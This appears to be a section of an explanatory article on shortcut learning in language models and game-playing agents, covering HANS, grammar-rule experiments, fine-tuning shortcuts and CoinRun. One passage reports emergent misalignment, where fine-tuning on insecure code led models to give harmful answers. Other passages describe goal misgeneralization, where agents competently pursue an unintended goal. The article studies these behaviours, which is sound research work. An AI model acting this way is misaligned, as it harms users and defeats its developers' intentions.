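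The added layer often improved accuracy on blurred or noisy images, artistic renditions and sketches. The most sensitive models gained the most, but the layer sometimes lowered DINOv2's accuracy. Training a ResNet-50 from the start with blur, colour changes and greyscale raised its accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Some of that gain may be unrelated to cameras, since training on greyscale images also helps a network recognise things without colour.

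## Do language models and game-playing agents follow the same pattern?

Language models and game-playing agents mostly follow the same pattern as image models. They learn shortcuts when the training data rarely or never separate the shortcut from the intended rule, and they rely on a shortcut less when some examples contradict it. But examples from a different task can also change which rule a model learns, and the same data can produce different rules in different training runs.

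### Word overlap in sentence pairs

In natural language inference, a model predicts whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right just by checking that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. That rule fails if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words.

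In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test called HANS for this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. They generated 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of the pairs, but the shortcuts predict that it does in all of them. They fine-tuned BERT, one of the best language models of the time, on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 pairs, and then tested it on HANS. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set.

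| The hypothesis follows if the premise contains it as | Pair where this is wrong | MNLI pairs for and against | BERT when shortcut is right | BERT when shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same words in any order | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 and 261 | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken string of words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 and 72 | 99% | 4% |
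| A complete clause or phrase | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 and 58 | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The difficulty of the sentences does not explain the failures, because people recruited online did about equally well whether the shortcut was right (75%) or wrong (77%).

About 11% of the relevant MNLI pairs contradict the word-overlap rule, a larger share of exceptions than the 5% in Waterbirds. However, 133 of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis. A model can handle those with a second shortcut based on the missing negation and still rely on word overlap for everything else.

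BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, although earlier tests had shown that it could tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the failure resulted more from the training data than from the model's limited capacity.

Adding 30,000 pairs built from the same templates raised BERT's score to 100% for all three shortcuts, without lowering its score on MNLI. The added pairs equal 8% of MNLI in size but contain about 57 times as many exceptions as MNLI does. Among pairs with complete word overlap, the share of exceptions rose from 11% to 47%. The experiment shows that near-balanced data can remove the shortcut, but it doesn't show that a few exceptions are enough.

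To test whether BERT had merely memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues left some of them out of the added data. BERT still improved from 0% to 100% on swapped subjects and objects. On passive sentences, the additions created a new shortcut. In one version, every added passive had a hypothesis that did not follow from the premise. BERT's score on passives where the hypothesis did follow then fell from 100% to 0%, apparently because it had learned that a passive premise means "does not follow". This resembles the table of shapes in which each new colour appears with only one shape.

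### How later models do on HANS

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested eight larger language models on HANS pairs without fine-tuning the models. The table shows some of the models' scores on pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Model and prompt | Same words | Unbroken string | Clause or phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, question only | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
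| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 100.0% | 61.3% | 94.0% |
| Gemini-Pro, question only | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| Llama 2 13B, question only | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, question only | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, three solved examples | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, reasoning step by step | 69.7% | 44.7% | 25.3% |

Without any additional training, GPT-4 did far better than BERT, but it still made many errors on two of the three types. These models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. HANS had also been public for years, and some of the models' training data may have included it.

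Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. Their results support this for Llama 2 when the prompt contains solved examples, but when it contains only the question, the 70B model did better than the 13B model on two of the three types. A low score is also weak evidence of a shortcut here, because every HANS pair has complete word overlap. With solved examples, Llama 2 70B answered that the hypothesis follows for almost every pair, which could mean that it relies on overlap or that it would give the same answer to nearly any pair.

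The same study added true but irrelevant statements such as "and green is not red" to ordinary MNLI pairs, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. This suggests that GPT-4 treats negation words as a clue to the answer. But repeated phrases without negation, such as "and red is red", also lowered accuracy, to 67.4%, so some of the drop probably comes from the strange wording.

### Two grammar rules for the same questions

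Tests on finished models can't show which part of the training data caused a shortcut. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) controlled the data completely by training small transformers from scratch on artificial English with a vocabulary of 72.

In the main task, a model turns a statement into a question. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules give this answer. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different answers for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the hierarchical rule correctly produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

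All 50,000 questions in the training data fit both rules. In the terms used for squares and circles, the cells that would separate the rules are empty. Qin and colleagues left the questions unchanged and varied a second set of 50,000 examples, in which the model only had to copy a statement. Some of these statements contained a *centre-embedded* clause, one between a subject and its verb, as in "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The others were *right-branching*, with any additional clause at the end.

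They trained 50 models on each mixture, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Every model answered ordinary test questions perfectly. The next table shows how the models answered questions on which the rules give different answers.

| Statements to copy | Rule the models learned |
|---|---|
| All centre-embedded | Mostly hierarchical |
| 10% right-branching | Stable runs split between the two rules |
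| 99% right-branching, 1% centre-embedded | Linear |
| All right-branching | Neither (about 25% correct, as with guessing) |

The copied statements influence which rule the model uses for questions, even though copying doesn't involve moving a verb and so none of them contradicts the linear rule. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which requires the model to predict every word in the sequence. In a right-branching sentence, the nearest noun is enough to predict a verb's form. When a clause of varying length separates the subject from its verb, the model does better if it keeps track of the sentence's structure. It can then use that structure for questions too.

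This adds to most of the image results, where training data weakened a shortcut by contradicting it. The closest parallel is the robot experiment in which filming a third object from both cameras removed a shortcut for two other objects.

A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, gave similar results. The shortcut is to make the verb agree with the nearest noun, which works for "The keys to the cabinets are here" but fails for "The keys to the cabinet are here". With 5% centre-embedded sentences in the training data, most models did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences where the two rules give different answers. With up to 50%, most models succeeded on both kinds.

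### Variety decides whether a model learns a rule at all

Qin and colleagues distinguish variety from complexity, and measure variety by counting the different syntax trees among the copied statements. Two sentences have the same tree if changing only their words turns one into the other. When they kept the amount of data constant and used only centre-embedded sentences as the copied statements, the results fell into three ranges.

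| Different syntax trees | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable training, but the hierarchical rule applies only to familiar structures |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable training |
| 50 or more | Reliable use of the hierarchical rule |

When 99% of the copied statements were right-branching, more variety in the remaining 1% also led the models to apply one rule consistently, but it was the linear rule. This kind of variety can therefore strengthen a shortcut. It discourages memorising, and the balance of sentence types influences which general rule the models learn instead.

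To measure instability, they recorded accuracy on the questions that separate the rules every 2,000 training steps and averaged the changes:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|,

where T is the set of checkpoints. A model that settles on one rule has a low value, and one that swings between rules has a high value. In the question task, the stable runs in the experiments on mixtures all ended at either 0% or 100%. Qin and colleagues attribute the swings to competition between the sentences that favour each rule. Small differences at the start or in the order of examples could then decide the outcome. Meanwhile, accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect, so an i.i.d. test would reveal neither the swings nor the differences between runs.

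An average over such runs would be misleading, because if half the models score 0% and half score 100%, no model behaves like the average of 50%. Qin and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to larger models or to training on many tasks. They also cite earlier work in which transformers pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text did learn the hierarchical rule. Ordinary text may supply the complex sentences that the artificial data lacked.

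### Shortcuts from fine-tuning

Developers usually adapt a large language model by fine-tuning it on a much smaller dataset, which can introduce a shortcut that the original model did not have. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, studied this with three models and four classification benchmarks. They compared the weights before and after fine-tuning:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base.

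Singular value decomposition, a standard method, breaks this change into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from largest to smallest. Keeping only the largest patterns reduced the accuracy gap between groups by up to a factor of five on CivilComments, the collection of online comments mentioned earlier, and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Keeping the smallest patterns, keeping a random selection, or restricting fine-tuning to a few patterns from the start did not produce the same gain.

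Sun and Troitskii infer that the model's response to the shortcut lies mainly in the small patterns. In a control experiment where fine-tuning had only a shortcut to learn, removing the small patterns restored the model's original behaviour. They call the evidence preliminary. If it holds up, developers could weaken some shortcuts after training without collecting new data or labelling groups.

Fine-tuning can also reduce errors that a model already makes. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) tests whether Llama models can extract patients' drug use from medical notes. The 70B model, without fine-tuning, wrongly reported drug use in 66% of the relevant notes that mentioned alcohol use and 29% of those that did not. For an 8B model fine-tuned on medical notes, the rates were 32% and 12%. For notes with and without smoking, the rates fell from 61% and 30% to 36% and 7%, so the gap barely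 changed (31 points for the 70B model, 29 for the 8B model). The two models also differ in size, so the effect of fine-tuning is uncertain. The paper suggests that the bias comes from pretraining, but it does not test this by varying the pretraining data.

Fine-tuning on more varied data may help models avoid shortcuts that the data does not contain. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used artificial examples of spurious correlations to fine-tune models that answer questions about images. The models then did better on kinds of correlation that were not in those examples, but worse overall.

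### When nobody has labelled the attribute

A program can detect word overlap. Other attributes of text, such as its tone or the writer's apparent intention, are harder to label, and researchers may not know which one is relevant. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the example of *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as those about ethics or personal advice.

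The 2026 paper interprets this as a shortcut. The fine-tuning data teach the task, but they also share a hidden property that correlates with it, which the model learns to reproduce elsewhere. This extends the concept beyond the earlier examples, because the property belongs to the answers the model learns to give. The paper's method looks for such a property without labels, then blocks the part of each training step that would increase the model's reliance on it. In theory, the method identifies the property more accurately when the correlation is stronger, so weak correlations may be harder to remove.

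Combination coverage is harder to measure for language models than for images, which limits the comparison between them. Researchers can count which combinations of shape and colour appear in a simple image dataset, but they can't list all the relevant attributes of a large language model's pretraining text, so its coverage is unknown. A combination missing from the fine-tuning data may be common in the pretraining data. Researchers also disagree about which correlations between words and labels are spurious, and changing a word to test one attribute often changes the meaning of the text.

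### CoinRun

Video games make such experiments easier, because a program generates the levels, so researchers can decide exactly which attributes occur together. Researchers usually train game-playing agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward.

CoinRun is a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test agents on new levels. The agent starts at the far left, must avoid obstacles and enemies, and receives its only reward for collecting a coin at the far right. Since the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent earns the same reward whether it has learned to go to the coin or to go to the end.

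Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels of this kind, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. This failure, in which an agent remains competent but acts as if it had a different goal, is called *goal misgeneralization*. An agent that got stuck or died would instead have failed from lack of skill.

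Success rates alone can hide the problem. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that runs to the right picks up many coins in passing, and the small difference could be due to better avoidance of obstacles.

Langosco and colleagues then varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares reduced them further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) instead varies the coin's position in every level, but only within the rightmost 20%. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere in the level. Neither result required training levels that covered all positions equally.

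A similar change worked less well in a maze, where the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was originally always in the upper right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent kept using the location as a shortcut until the region was quite large.

The CoinRun agent had also learned more than one shortcut. One of its outputs chooses actions and another estimates future reward. The estimate was highest at the wall where the coin normally lies, and a visible coin made no clear difference to it. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the estimate was highest just before the wall. Testing only one output would not have shown that the actions followed "move right" while the estimate followed "reach the wall".

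In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. This resembles the preference for colour in image classifiers, but it may be less consistent in agents. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports on more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of the maze. They learned to detect the goal through an arbitrary one of the image's colour channels. Repeating the training with a different random seed could change the agent's preference, much as it changed the grammar rule that models learned in the language experiments.

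### How many exceptions does an agent need?

Two per cent is not a general threshold. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, point out that the CoinRun study tested no shares between 0% and 2%. They built three simpler maze games and varied the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the shortcut from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

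| Game | Intended goal | Shortcut | Share at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

They also show why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels separates the two goals. An agent that follows the shortcut does as well as possible in all other levels and loses at most 1 in each of these, so its average loss is at most

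(1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α.

If training can stop at any agent whose average is within ε of the best, it can stop at one that uses the shortcut whenever α ≤ ε. With α = 1%, that agent's average is at most 0.01 below the best in training. If every level separates the goals after deployment, the gap could be up to 100 times as large. This shows that the failure is possible but not that it will happen, because the argument doesn't account for which rules a network tends to learn.

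Unlike an image classifier, an agent also influences the data it learns from. A classifier gets a label for every image, but an agent that always runs past the cheese may rarely get the reward for reaching it. The agent could therefore need more exceptions, although none of these experiments isolates that effect.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that select training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent that follows the shortcut has high regret in exactly the levels where the shortcut and the intended goal require different behavior, so these methods use those levels more often. Unlike Group DRO, they don't need group labels, but they do need a reward that is correct even in these unusual levels.

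In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the original levels separated the goals. The most advanced one, which also edits levels to create similar ones, worked in all three games at every share of such levels above zero, but only when a program calculated the best possible reward exactly. When it estimated that reward from the agent's attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The agent rarely achieved a high reward in the levels with few chests, so the method underestimated the best possible reward there.

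If the cheese is in the corner in every training level, selecting levels cannot help, just as reweighting cannot help when the data has no examples of some combination of label and spurious feature. The editing method could still prevent the failure if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner.
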